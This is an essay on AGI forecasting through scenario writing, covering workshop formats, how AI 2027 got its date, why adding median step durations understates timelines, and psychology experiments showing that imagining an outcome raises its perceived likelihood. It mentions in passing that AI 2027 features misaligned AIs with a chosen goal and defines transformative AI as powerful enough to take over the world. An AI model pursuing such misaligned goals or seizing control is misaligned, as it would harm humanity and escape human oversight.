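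If Lifland is right about the push, the details of the format may not matter much, and a disciplined forecaster with a free afternoon could get most of the benefit at home.

### Versions with less questioning

Romeo Dean and a co-organiser soon ran a modified version for AISST, a student group concerned with AI safety. The students read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between writing silently and talking in small groups. The organisers dropped the step where participants made estimates about each other's scenarios, and thought this improved the workshop.

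In their place, the students made the seven benchmark forecasts mentioned earlier, using private questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The organisers later thought seven was too many for the time available and would have kept about three: GPQA, a set of very hard science questions; SWE-bench, which tests whether an AI can fix bugs in real software; and a rating of chatbots based on people's votes between their answers. Benchmark forecasts are far easier to score than conditional medians, but they are only a proxy for timeline forecasts.

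Lifland, Kokotajlo and two colleagues ran an even shorter version in late 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. In their template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, they allotted 75 minutes for writing, with 35 for the run-up to the first AGI and 40 for what came after, but recommended more time if possible. They asked each writer for a "genuine best guess" rather than a scenario meant to entertain or prove a point. They acknowledged that any forecast this specific would be inaccurate, but asked writers to be as accurate as they could.

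Unlike the dialogue, the template included suggested definitions. AGI meant an AI as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and faster and cheaper than human labour. Superintelligence meant an AI about as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. The prompts covered which company would get there first, how far behind the others would be, whether anyone would steal the model, and how the scenario would end for humanity. None required a probability, and the template had no space for other people's credences. It also assumed that someone would eventually create AGI. A participant with a median AGI timeline of 40 years, like Erdil's in 2023, would have had 35 minutes to write a scenario covering those four decades.

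*Dave Kasten's AGI-by-2027 vignette* is a scenario Kasten wrote at the workshop and later published. He said that he held it very loosely and expected readers to find at least one thing in it that made no sense. In his story, Anthropic creates AGI in early to mid-2027, but superintelligence doesn't arrive until about 2037. Readers criticized this ten-year gap most. One saw no barrier that would keep AI near human level for that long, and another thought about five years was more likely. Kasten had an intuition behind the gap, but said he added it while running out of time and wanting to provoke debate. Before publishing, he considered blurring the date to "203X", but left it as he wrote it in the workshop.

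This was a success in one way, because a specific date revealed a disagreement that nobody had been looking for. One reader urged Kasten to work out his reasons, since he would either change his mind or find a new argument that might change other people's minds. But 2037 shouldn't be scored as a considered forecast, even though the instructions asked for one.

Another text from the conference, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)’s AGI scenario*, is credited to an AI model. In it, Google DeepMind creates AGI in late 2026, the United Nations sets up an oversight body by early 2027, and nearly everything goes well. One reader found it vacuous about how anyone solved or avoided the hard problems. It still has dates, institutions and a good deal of technical detail, so a completed template is poor evidence that someone has thought a forecast through.

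In a January 2025 comment on the dialogue that Habryka moderated, Kokotajlo wrote that he and others had run versions of the exercise several times. People had told him that the discussion was less valuable than forcing themselves to write out a median scenario, so more recent runs had mostly kept only the writing.

Kokotajlo's group later held a scenario contest, which drew about 15 entries. He told Sun that most were of very low quality. This fits Lifland's idea that people mainly need a push, since a contest has no fixed afternoon for writing and no organiser timing the work. Public judging may also have discouraged people. Sun was planning a half-day workshop in San Francisco for people from a range of backgrounds.

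At least two AI workshops in 2026 used scenarios for other purposes. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a meeting in Washington that July, where 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations mapped two very different futures and then worked back to actions worth taking in 2026. Such a plan can be useful even if nobody says which future is more likely. In *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, Hermann (2026) reports on a workshop held by SCRIPTS, a Berlin research group, where each group of five had to develop a dystopian, utopian or ambivalent future for the next ten years. Hermann, who had always been somewhat sceptical of utopias, guided the utopian group and says the exercise left participants hopeful.

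The Berlin organisers assigned the type of future in advance, so the finished stories gave no evidence about which future was more likely, yet participants left with a different outlook. Writing a detailed story about AGI in 2027 might shift a timeline forecast in the same way, which should concern anyone who runs best-guess workshops.

### Four benefits and how to test them

The organisers claimed four benefits for scenario writing: clarification, new considerations, communication and a forecast on record. They could test for each of these, but they would need something other than a satisfaction survey.

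They used "clarification" to mean, for example, finding that an abstract view is hard to turn into events, or that two of one's views don't fit together. Suppose a participant gives superintelligence a 50% chance by 2032, but her median for AGI is 2031 and she is sure that superintelligence will come at least five years after AGI. Superintelligence by 2032 would then require AGI by 2027, which she considers much less likely than 50%. She might not notice the conflict until she had to put the events in order. Organisers could count such conflicts in participants' answers before and after writing, and ask again a month later to see whether the corrections had lasted.

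Kokotajlo gave Sun examples of considerations that came to him through writing. Writing *What 2026 looks like* made him ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings and how companies would train them to answer. He said he wouldn't have thought about this otherwise. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that once one company pulled ahead, its rivals would have a reason to call for regulation and transparency.

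Kokotajlo's favourite example came from a war game his team played while preparing *AI 2027*. Someone proposed having very capable AIs design reliable lie detectors. Governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, and a president could test his own officials for loyalty. The team hadn't been thinking about this at all. The example is a reason to be careful about cutting the group part of a workshop, although a war game is much livelier than a discussion of conditional medians.

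To test this benefit fairly, researchers could give some people two hours to write a scenario and others two hours to list considerations under plain headings. Judges who didn't know which method each person had used would then rate the ideas. For timeline forecasts, the judges should also consider whether each idea affects the forecast date, because lie detectors, for example, could matter a great deal for treaties but shift no one's median by even a month.

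Communication is probably the easiest benefit to measure. One person could read the writer's scenario while another sees only the writer's median and range, and both could then guess how the writer would answer a set of further questions. If the first person's guesses are no closer, the scenario has conveyed little that is relevant to those questions. The credences that Kokotajlo wanted everyone to give would have helped with this too, because a surprising answer can alert the writer that a reader has interpreted a stage differently than intended.

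Writers have to share a forecast to put it on record. Six participants in the five-stage workshop agreed to share their scenarios publicly, three of them anonymously, compared with 23 who answered the survey. The six may well have been more confident or experienced than the rest, so we can't infer much about the whole group's accuracy from theirs. Kokotajlo told Sun that people don't write scenarios partly because they fear criticism, which they can avoid by keeping their thoughts off paper. Some participants worked in the AI industry, and the organisers said the scenarios used no confidential information. People who have to leave out what they know from work may be unable to publish their best guess.

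### The limits of the feedback

Nearly all of the 23 survey respondents approved of the workshop, which is a good result for a first attempt. However, these were people who had chosen to spend hours on AI forecasting. Anyone who found the idea silly probably did not attend, and the survey covers only those who filled it out.

The workshop also had no comparison group that spent the same hours reading about trends, building a model or arguing without a scenario, so the survey can't show that writing a scenario was better than any of these. The organisers' published account gives no forecasts from before and after the workshop, so it doesn't show whether anyone's median forecast changed or became more accurate.

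Participants' preference for writing over discussion is weak evidence about which part to keep. In the five-stage workshop, the discussion sessions also included reading two other people's scenarios, revising one's own and answering several difficult conditional questions. Participants may have disliked the questions more than the talking itself. The students' workshop fits that explanation, since its organisers removed the questions, kept the small groups and were happy with the result. In his later runs, Kokotajlo mostly removed the talking as well. People can also enjoy writing down what they already believe and tire of hearing objections that ought to change their minds.

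Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, commented under the 2023 dialogue that he understood Kokotajlo and others had run the exercise several times and that participants found it valuable, but he wasn't sure "how much people have actually changed their mind". He still thought that trying this approach might plausibly be the most important result of the dialogue. Kokotajlo confirmed in reply that people had found the exercise valuable, but did not say whether anyone had changed their mind.

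In the same thread, Greenblatt, Cotra and Erdil all said their timelines had become shorter since the dialogue. Greenblatt and Cotra mainly cited faster benchmark progress than they had expected, and Erdil was especially struck by the growth of AI companies' revenue. None of them credited a scenario, but scenarios may still have an effect, because the three were looking back on more than a year of news and the effect of a few hours' writing would be hard to notice beside it.

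With little extra work, the organisers of the student workshop could have tested whether writing scenarios affects forecast accuracy. They could have randomly assigned half the students to forecast the benchmarks before writing their scenarios and the other half to forecast them afterwards, then compared the two halves' scores on 31 January 2025. With one small group and seven related questions, chance would probably have obscured any real difference, but the organisers of the other workshops could have done the same and pooled the results.

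## What does a median scenario say about a median date?

Most of the workshops asked for a median scenario, but a median requires things that can be put in order. Dates can be ordered from early to late, but scenarios have no single order because they differ in when AGI arrives, which company builds it, how governments react, and in many other ways.

Taking the median of each feature separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely: AGI arrives in 2028 with ten companies at the frontier, in 2032 with one, or in 2045 with three. Her median date is 2032 and her median number of companies is three, but none of the three futures has both.

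A writer has to decide what "median scenario" means. She can take her median date and write a believable story that ends there. She can write a modal scenario, the most likely single course of events. Or she can build the story step by step, giving each step its median duration, and see when it ends. This last method tends to give a date that is too early, though it looks the most careful because the date seems to follow from the story.

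### Adding up median durations

Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a median duration of one year. The durations are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.8. A step then takes between five months and two and a quarter years about two-thirds of the time. The durations are skewed because a step can finish at most a year early but run several years late.

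A writer who gives every step its median duration will end the story after five years. If the durations are independent, though, the median of the total is about 6.3 years. No exact formula exists for this, but the Fenton-Wilkinson approximation treats the total as another lognormal variable with the correct mean and variance. Each step has a mean of 1.38 years and a variance of 1.70, so the total has a mean of 6.89 and a variance of 8.50. Then

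median = mean ÷ √(1 + variance ÷ mean²) = 6.89 ÷ √(1 + 8.50 ÷ 47.4) ≈ 6.3 years.

Although the writer was right about every step, there is only about a 28% chance that all five will be finished within five years. The quick steps don't save enough time to make up for the slow ones. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one step will take more than two years, and her story includes no such delay.

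The size of the error depends on how closely the durations rise and fall together. A single unknown, such as how much computing power AGI needs, might make every step fast or every step slow. If the durations move together perfectly, their medians add up to the median of the total.

| How the five durations are related | Median total | Chance of finishing within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.3 years | 28% |
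| Partly related (correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms) | 5.7 years | 42% |
| Rise and fall together perfectly | 5.0 years | 50% |

Skew matters too. The medians of independent steps would also add up to the median total time if each step were as likely to be early by any given amount as late by the same amount.

Lifland has described a case of this in his own forecasts. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that his median was about 2032 for an Automated Coder and about 2035 for AI better than top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks. These medians are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. A scenario built from his median durations would therefore reach the later milestone in about 2033, well before his stated median of 2035. He attributed the difference to adding two long-tailed distributions.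 He also thinks the time to the first milestone and the time from the first to the second are quite correlated, because both depend on how much progress a given amount of research and computing power produces. By the reasoning above, this correlation should shrink the gap, but it evidently doesn't remove it.

### The most likely story

Choosing the most likely duration for each step makes the problem worse. A skewed distribution peaks before its median, and in the five-step example the most likely duration of each step is only about six months. Those five durations add up to 2.6 years, but the most likely total is about 5.4 years.

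The same thing happens with surprises. Lifland told Filan that a scenario might be "degenerate" if its writers put down the most likely event at each point. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, but over three years there is about a two-thirds chance that something will. He thought that AI 2027 probably had too few strange events. If it had included more, though, critics could have pointed to any particular one as absurd, and that event would indeed have been very unlikely.

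*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, made a similar complaint under the heading "Mode ≠ Median". The reviewer found the story unrealistically smooth and listed possible interruptions, such as tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan or a criminal case against an important chief executive. Surprises can also speed AI up, but he thought they could slow it down more, which is the skew in the five-step example. A commenter's median for AGI was in the second half of 2028, but he said the progress in AI 2027 was close to his modal timeline, which is consistent with that median.

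### Detail and probability

Every detail that a writer adds makes the whole story less likely, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 85% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.85⁸, or about 27%. With two more steps of the same kind, it falls to 20%. (Experiments have found that people often judge a more detailed story to be the likelier one.)

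AI 2027 has far more than eight steps. Its writers had to give the misaligned AIs a specific goal, and Lifland recalled thinking the one they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. That choice alone caps the probability of the complete story at about 20%. Kokotajlo agreed, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the chance of literally this scenario happening was extremely small, but he still expected what happens to resemble it in many ways.

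He has a point, because every fully detailed future is improbable, including the one that will occur. A reader who cares about the date needs to know which details affect it. If only five of the eight steps in the example affect when AGI arrives, the chance that all five happen is 44%, and the date holds even if the other three fail. In AI 2027, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election. The writers had asked people in Washington who would win, found that nobody knew, and picked a best guess. In an earlier draft, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law. When that didn't happen, the writers rewrote the story with basically no meaningful regulation and kept AGI in 2027.

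A writer can also use an improbable story to answer someone who doubts that any route to an early date exists. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write AI 2027, told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that people heard company leaders predict AGI in three years and thought it was crazy, given what chatbots could do at the time. He wanted to supply the "transitional fossils", the stages in between. He also said that the median outcome for a forecast like this was total humiliation. Supplying the stages is a good reason to write in detail, even if the particular stages turn out to be wrong. But the story only shows that a fast route is conceivable, so a reader who already accepted that should barely change his forecast.

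### How AI 2027 got its date

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was then 2027. Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group, joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Around December 2024, they wrote the draft that became the published version, one period at a time, starting from the end of 2024. When they reached the wildest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games for ideas. More than 100 people commented on the draft at the end of December. Alexander then rewrote it several times to make it more engaging.

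AI 2027 began as a story that ended near the median forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, but the group published the scenario in April with its dates unchanged. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In it, Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and added that it would be "annoying to change". Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would go at least that quickly.

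The story also has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027. Lifland told Filan he wasn't sure of the figures, but thought Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence may have been 2030 even when they started. If so, the scenario was near the median for AGI but earlier than the median for superintelligence from the first draft.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* blamed the scenario's early date on repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. The scenario's authors give an account that suggests a simpler explanation, that the date came from the overall timeline they started with, which was close to what Kokotajlo already believed. The step-by-step method doesn't seem to have produced the date, though it may well have made the story too smooth.

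The year didn't come from the numerical forecasts that accompanied the scenario either. The group did most of the work on computing power early and copied the results into the story. It built the timelines model after the date was set, when moving AGI to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Lifland said the forecast of how fast AI would progress after it automated coding had some influence on the spacing of the milestones. Otherwise the models mainly served to explain the group's reasoning.

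### Did writing it change the authors' forecasts?

Both men's medians changed while they worked on AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their reasons. Kokotajlo said he moved his from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. The argument involves estimating when AI will reach the top scores on existing benchmarks, and then how long it will take to get from there to AI that can do the real work. He also said that events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had probably shaped his intuitions and so made the argument convincing.

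Lifland's median moved much further, and in the opposite direction. He gave 2038 in a survey for the scenario workshop in January 2024, 2035 in the middle of that year, 2032 in December and 2031 at publication. He had forgotten exactly why he made the first change, but thought it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In December, early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI systems had done better than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. In April, two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. He chose 2030 for that milestone, because the model might be wrong, and 2031 for AGI.

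Neither of them credits writing the story. It may have influenced them without their noticing, and Lifland's memory of 2024 is patchy, but they cite a quantitative model, benchmark results and other people's opinions. The influence of other people should worry anyone who runs these projects, because a team that spends a year writing a story set in 2027 also spends that year talking to a lead author who believes in that date. It was sensible for Lifland's median to move if his colleagues gave him good arguments, but if it moved because everyone around him took short timelines for granted, the project made its members agree without giving them any better reason to.

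They do say that the writing taught them about things other than dates. For the scenario's happier ending, the group tried for some time to write a version in which a few months' delay was not enough to make AI safe, and humanity succeeded anyway. They couldn't make it realistic because it needed political cooperation they didn't believe in. Lifland thought this was worth knowing. Kokotajlo had a comparable experience in 2021. He had meant *What 2026 looks like* to continue through AGI, but he told Patel that by 2027 in the story, AI was starting to automate research and everything became too confusing and uncertain. He deleted the last chapter and published the rest. His median at the time was about 2029, so the published scenario stopped before AGI, the event most people would have wanted it to date.

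### The dispute over the year

The title drew more attention to the year than the authors had expected. Lifland told Filan that some readers fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to find that it wasn't the authors' median. He still thought many people had learned the right lesson, that AGI could come quickly. Kokotajlo had been more relaxed in 2025, when he said some people took the story as a confident prediction but most didn't seem to.

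About nine months after publication, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post had compared an old mode with a new median, or with the output of a new model. This exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but a reader who compared the scenario's title with his new median would have thought the delay was a year longer. The group admitted that the mistake was easy to make, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

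Some of the papers had also used the date that the model gave when every input was set to its median. This date can differ a lot from the median of many runs that draw the inputs at random from their full ranges, for much the same reason as with the five steps. The inputs were also Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. In the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reader asked whether the group had complained to the press. The group had written to the contact address of each publication, and only one replied, denying that anything was wrong.

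A handful of articles isn't enough to show how common the misunderstanding was among ordinary readers. Critics also had other objections. One thought that with medians of 2028 and 2031, the authors should have set the story in 2029 or 2030, and found it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year. Another worried that when 2028 came without the predicted disasters, people would dismiss the whole field of AI safety. He also thought more disclaimers wouldn't have helped, because the format, with its precise dates and pages of supporting research, made the authors sound more confident than they were.

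One co-author replied that a modal date is fine as long as it falls between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. He added that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say was better than writing by committee. The writers were open about the date from the first day, but the percentile rule would have allowed 2030 just as easily, so it can't explain why they chose 2027. They chose it mostly because a nearly finished draft already used that year.

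The same author thought the worry about 2028 was very reasonable. He said the group probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at the launch, or taken the time to move the story back when Kokotajlo's median changed. The group has since added a paragraph on this to the foreword. He hoped future scenarios would be set further out and that the group would communicate its distributions better.

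### The case for broad distributions

Toby Ord thinks it is a mistake to name a year at all. In a 2026 essay that overlaid the three curves from the Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil dialogue, he argued that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people still disagree about the date, and many of them are very uncertain themselves. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that nearly everyone who disagrees is wrong.

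Ord's main example was Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines. In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 was the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, about four years away. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10%, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord pointed out that an audience would hear "four years" as something like three to five, and miss most of this range.

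He also divided the forecast by American presidential terms, giving a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Although the most likely year falls in the current term, the next term is more likely overall. So even the mode depends on whether the forecaster counts in years or presidential terms. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared about two times in three.

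Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. He loosely defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong. He expected trouble when 2027 ended, because so many outlets had reported an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction. He wrote that academics may mean a named year as a median, but most people think they can start complaining once that year arrives.

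Readers of the essay liked the argument but saw a practical difficulty. One said that most of his friends couldn't follow a probability distribution, and that even "between 2030 and 2040" seemed uselessly vague to them. Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader would have given the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. Either would be much better than a single year, and would fit on one line at the top of a scenario.

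Erdil had raised the same issue in 2023, when he warned that his median world didn't represent the range of outcomes he found plausible. A reader could learn almost nothing from that scenario about how uncertain he was.

### Several scenarios at different percentiles

A forecaster could remedy this by writing more than one scenario. They would first settle on a distribution, then pick dates at, say, its 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles, and write a short scenario ending at each. This also avoids the problem of adding up steps, because the end date comes from the distribution and the writer has to find events that fit it. The 80th-percentile scenario would need some serious delays, which a smooth best guess handles worst.

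The stories would have to differ in more than their dates. Ord thought that if transformative AI arrived within two years, it would probably involve something like the events of AI 2027, with the same president and leading companies. By 2035 the technology might have changed completely, a crash might have ruined today's leading companies, and China might have caught up in chips or invaded Taiwan. These differences are partly why redating AI 2027 would have been so much work. They also mean that a forecaster who writes only the early story never has to think about what would delay transformative AI for ten years.

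Kokotajlo has said he wants a tree of scenarios so that readers won't mistake one branch for the future. AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and one in which they slow down, and in 2025 his group was working on two more branches. The two published endings split late in 2027, after AI has already automated AI research, so they show uncertainty about how things will turn out but almost none about when. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations instead started with 25 factors that might shape the course of AI and built a set of scenarios by varying the most important ones. The set covers more possibilities than one best guess, but it isn't a timeline forecast unless someone attaches probabilities to the scenarios.

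A later date in a scenario's title doesn't always represent a later percentile of a forecast. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. As TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* points out, this is a recommendation, not a prediction, and in the scenario superintelligence could otherwise have arrived around 2030. The thirteen years between the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* therefore don't mean that the group pushed its forecast back by that much.

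AI 2027 took roughly five people more than half a year, so few groups could write three scenarios in that much detail, although a workshop could manage three one-page sketches. Scenarios for the late end of the distribution are also very hard to write. According to one of Ord's readers, Kokotajlo's published forecast for superintelligence had a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2195, and nobody can write a useful year-by-year account of the next 170 years. Even at the 80th percentile, a writer might do better to describe what is holding AI back in 2035 and leave the ending open.

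## What do experiments show about imagining and writing out a future?

Writing a story in which AGI arrives in 2028 may give a forecaster better reasons to predict that date, or it may only make that date easier to picture. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how imagining an event affects people's estimates of its probability. They mostly asked students about elections, sports and case histories, but some of their tasks closely resemble the exercises in a scenario workshop.

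### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. The students who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than the other students did, although imagining the result gave them no new evidence.

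In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, one of the prestigious matches played after the season. But the two groups didn't differ in their predictions of the team's record for the season. Writing a scenario in a workshop could likewise shift someone's forecast for AGI without changing her forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, so benchmark forecasts may be a poor way to check whether the workshop has influenced people.

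Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, our habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If that is right, a writer can't assume that her forecast changed because of the good reasons she found while writing, since picturing the ending might have changed it just as much.

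Other researchers have found the same effect with written explanations. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote down why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely. In another experiment, people who had explained a social theory were still more confident in it a week later.

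Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a reason why explaining or imagining a possibility makes people more confident in it. To do either, people temporarily assume that the possibility is true and ask how well it would account for what they know. Meanwhile, they look for different information, weigh the evidence differently and neglect alternatives. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

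Writing a staged scenario is a task of this kind. When Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 story, he took each year as given before writing the next, and the template from The Curve told writers to assume that someone would eventually create AGI. The conditional questions carry the same risk, because a participant has to suppose that stages 1 to 4 of someone else's story have happened before she can say what she would believe after stage 4. If Koehler is right, a few minutes of supposing this could make the story seem more likely to her, even if she answers the questions sensibly.

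### Adding a second story

Hirt and Markman measured the size of the effect and tested a way to counter it. In the spring of 1993 they recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball. Everyone spent 15 minutes reading about the seven teams in one division of the National League. Some then wrote an explanation of how the Montreal Expos might have come first, and some of those went on to explain how a different team might have come first. Finally, everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would win the division.

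| What people explained before forecasting | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The Expos winning | 69% |
| The Expos winning, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos winning, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos winning, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| The Expos winning, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Writing a short explanation of an Expos win raised baseball fans' average forecast by 23 percentage points, which multiplied the odds by about 2.6. By comparison, when Cotra worked through Kokotajlo's six hypothetical stages in 2023, each of the first three changed her odds by less than a factor of 2, even though they were supposed to be major advances in AI.

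The Philadelphia Phillies won the division that year and the Expos came second, so the fans who had explained an Expos win made the worse forecasts. If the Expos had won, the same bias would have made those forecasts look better. An experiment like this shows that writing an explanation can change a forecast without new evidence, but one result isn't enough to measure how much accuracy people lose.

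A second explanation almost completely removed the effect, but only if people could believe it. The Marlins were in their first season, and hardly anyone thought they could win. Explaining a Marlins victory left the forecast for the Expos at 64%, not reliably different from 69%. Hirt and Markman think that people who construct a convincing alternative realise that the outcome is less predictable than it seemed and start to consider other possibilities. People who struggle to construct one may conclude that there are no serious alternatives.

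During the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo suggested something similar. In his proposal, which Habryka published, Cotra or Erdil would sketch a world in which 2035 passes without AGI, even though no ban, heavy regulation or war has slowed AI down. Kokotajlo would then say why he found it implausible. This is a good way to run a debate, but it probably wouldn't have kept him from being swayed by his own story, because he would have treated the slow scenario much as the fans treated the Marlins. He would have done better to write the slow scenario himself and keep revising it until he half believed it.

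Returning people to their original forecast doesn't necessarily make them accurate, as another of Hirt and Markman's experiments shows. They gave 307 students information about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including their answers to a test of risk-taking. Both firefighters had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the information showed no link between risk-taking and success. Students who wrote nothing still estimated the correlation at 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who explained why risk-takers might succeed put it at 0.65, and those who explained why risk-takers might fail put it at −0.17. Students who explained two different relationships gave averages between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the estimate from students who wrote nothing.

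The two explanations therefore brought the students back to the view they would have held anyway, which the information they had didn't support. Writing both an early and a late AGI scenario may likewise cancel the effect of the early one, and leave a forecaster no more accurate than if she had written neither.

Students who had explained only one relationship also mentioned fewer possible relationships when they justified their estimates, an average of 1.29 compared with 1.55 among students who had done maths problems instead and 1.58 among those who had written two explanations. Writing may bring up new considerations, as workshop organisers hope, but a person who writes a single story may think of many new details within it and fewer alternatives to it.

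The students had no warning that their judgement had shifted. Those who had written one explanation were about as confident in their estimates as those who had written two or none. This is another reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys, because a participant whose forecast has moved towards her own story would probably feel that the session had gone well.

In a further experiment with 548 students, a second story changed forecasts even when it had the same winner. Hirt and Markman asked the students about a match between two invented high school football teams. Those who explained a convincing win for one team favoured that team in their forecasts. Those who went on to explain a narrow win for the same team did not, although the facts they remembered still favoured it. A forecaster could perhaps get some of the benefit by writing two different routes to the same date. I am not confident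 this would work for AI timelines, because the route and the date are closely connected, so a second scenario with a believable later date is safer.

The order may also matter. In these experiments it made no difference which explanation people wrote first, but *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an earlier firefighter experiment in which people who explained both relationships still leaned towards the one they had explained first. The paper contrasts explaining one relationship after the other with the approach of business scenario planners, who ask managers to develop several stories before favouring any of them. The earlier researcher also had people describe both relationships before they saw any information, and this worked equally well. A workshop could easily allow for any effect of order by having half the participants begin with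 the late scenario.

### Extra detail

Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, but people's estimates often go the other way, and expertise doesn't prevent it. In July 1982, psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension together with an invasion, so the more demanding event seemed more than three times as likely. (These are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating.)

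Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Similarly, someone who reads a single detailed scenario about AI can't compare it with a plainer version to see that the detail has raised their estimate.

The two averages can't both be right, but either could be wrong. The forecasters who saw only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14% may have been too low. A scenario can correct an overly sceptical forecast by describing a way the event could happen that the reader had overlooked, as Scott Alexander hoped AI 2027 would. But a reader whose estimate has tripled can't tell just from how plausible the scenario feels whether he has learned about a neglected possibility or only enjoyed a coherent story.

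He can check by estimating the parts separately. If he thinks the invasion of Poland has a 0.3% chance, he can't give a 0.47% chance to both the invasion and the suspension happening.

Asking for numbers of cases also helps. In another experiment, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the larger figure, even though it is part of the first. The psychologists asked other students to estimate how many men out of 100 were over 55, and then how many were in each group. Only 11% made the mistake. A workshop organiser could similarly ask the reader to picture 100 possible futures and say in how many stage 1 happens, and then in how many of those stage 2 happens as well. These questions would replace asking how plausible stage 3 is.

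### When every future has a story

If writing one story is risky and writing two is better, a forecaster might do better still by writing as many as possible. Businesses pay consultants to lead exercises in which clients imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would and write a full account of what could lead to each. This should make the clients less overconfident.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who compared experts' political predictions with what happened, tested scenario exercises. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, participants saw several alternative scenarios before they started their analysis, in the hope that this would open their minds. Tetlock's best-known finding was that "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas, predict better than "hedgehogs", who reason from one big theory. Econlib (2006) presents the scenario exercises as an exception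 to this finding.

An open mind could become a handicap here. Foxes may find each story plausible in turn and raise its probability without lowering those of the other stories, while hedgehogs can dismiss a story that conflicts with their theory.

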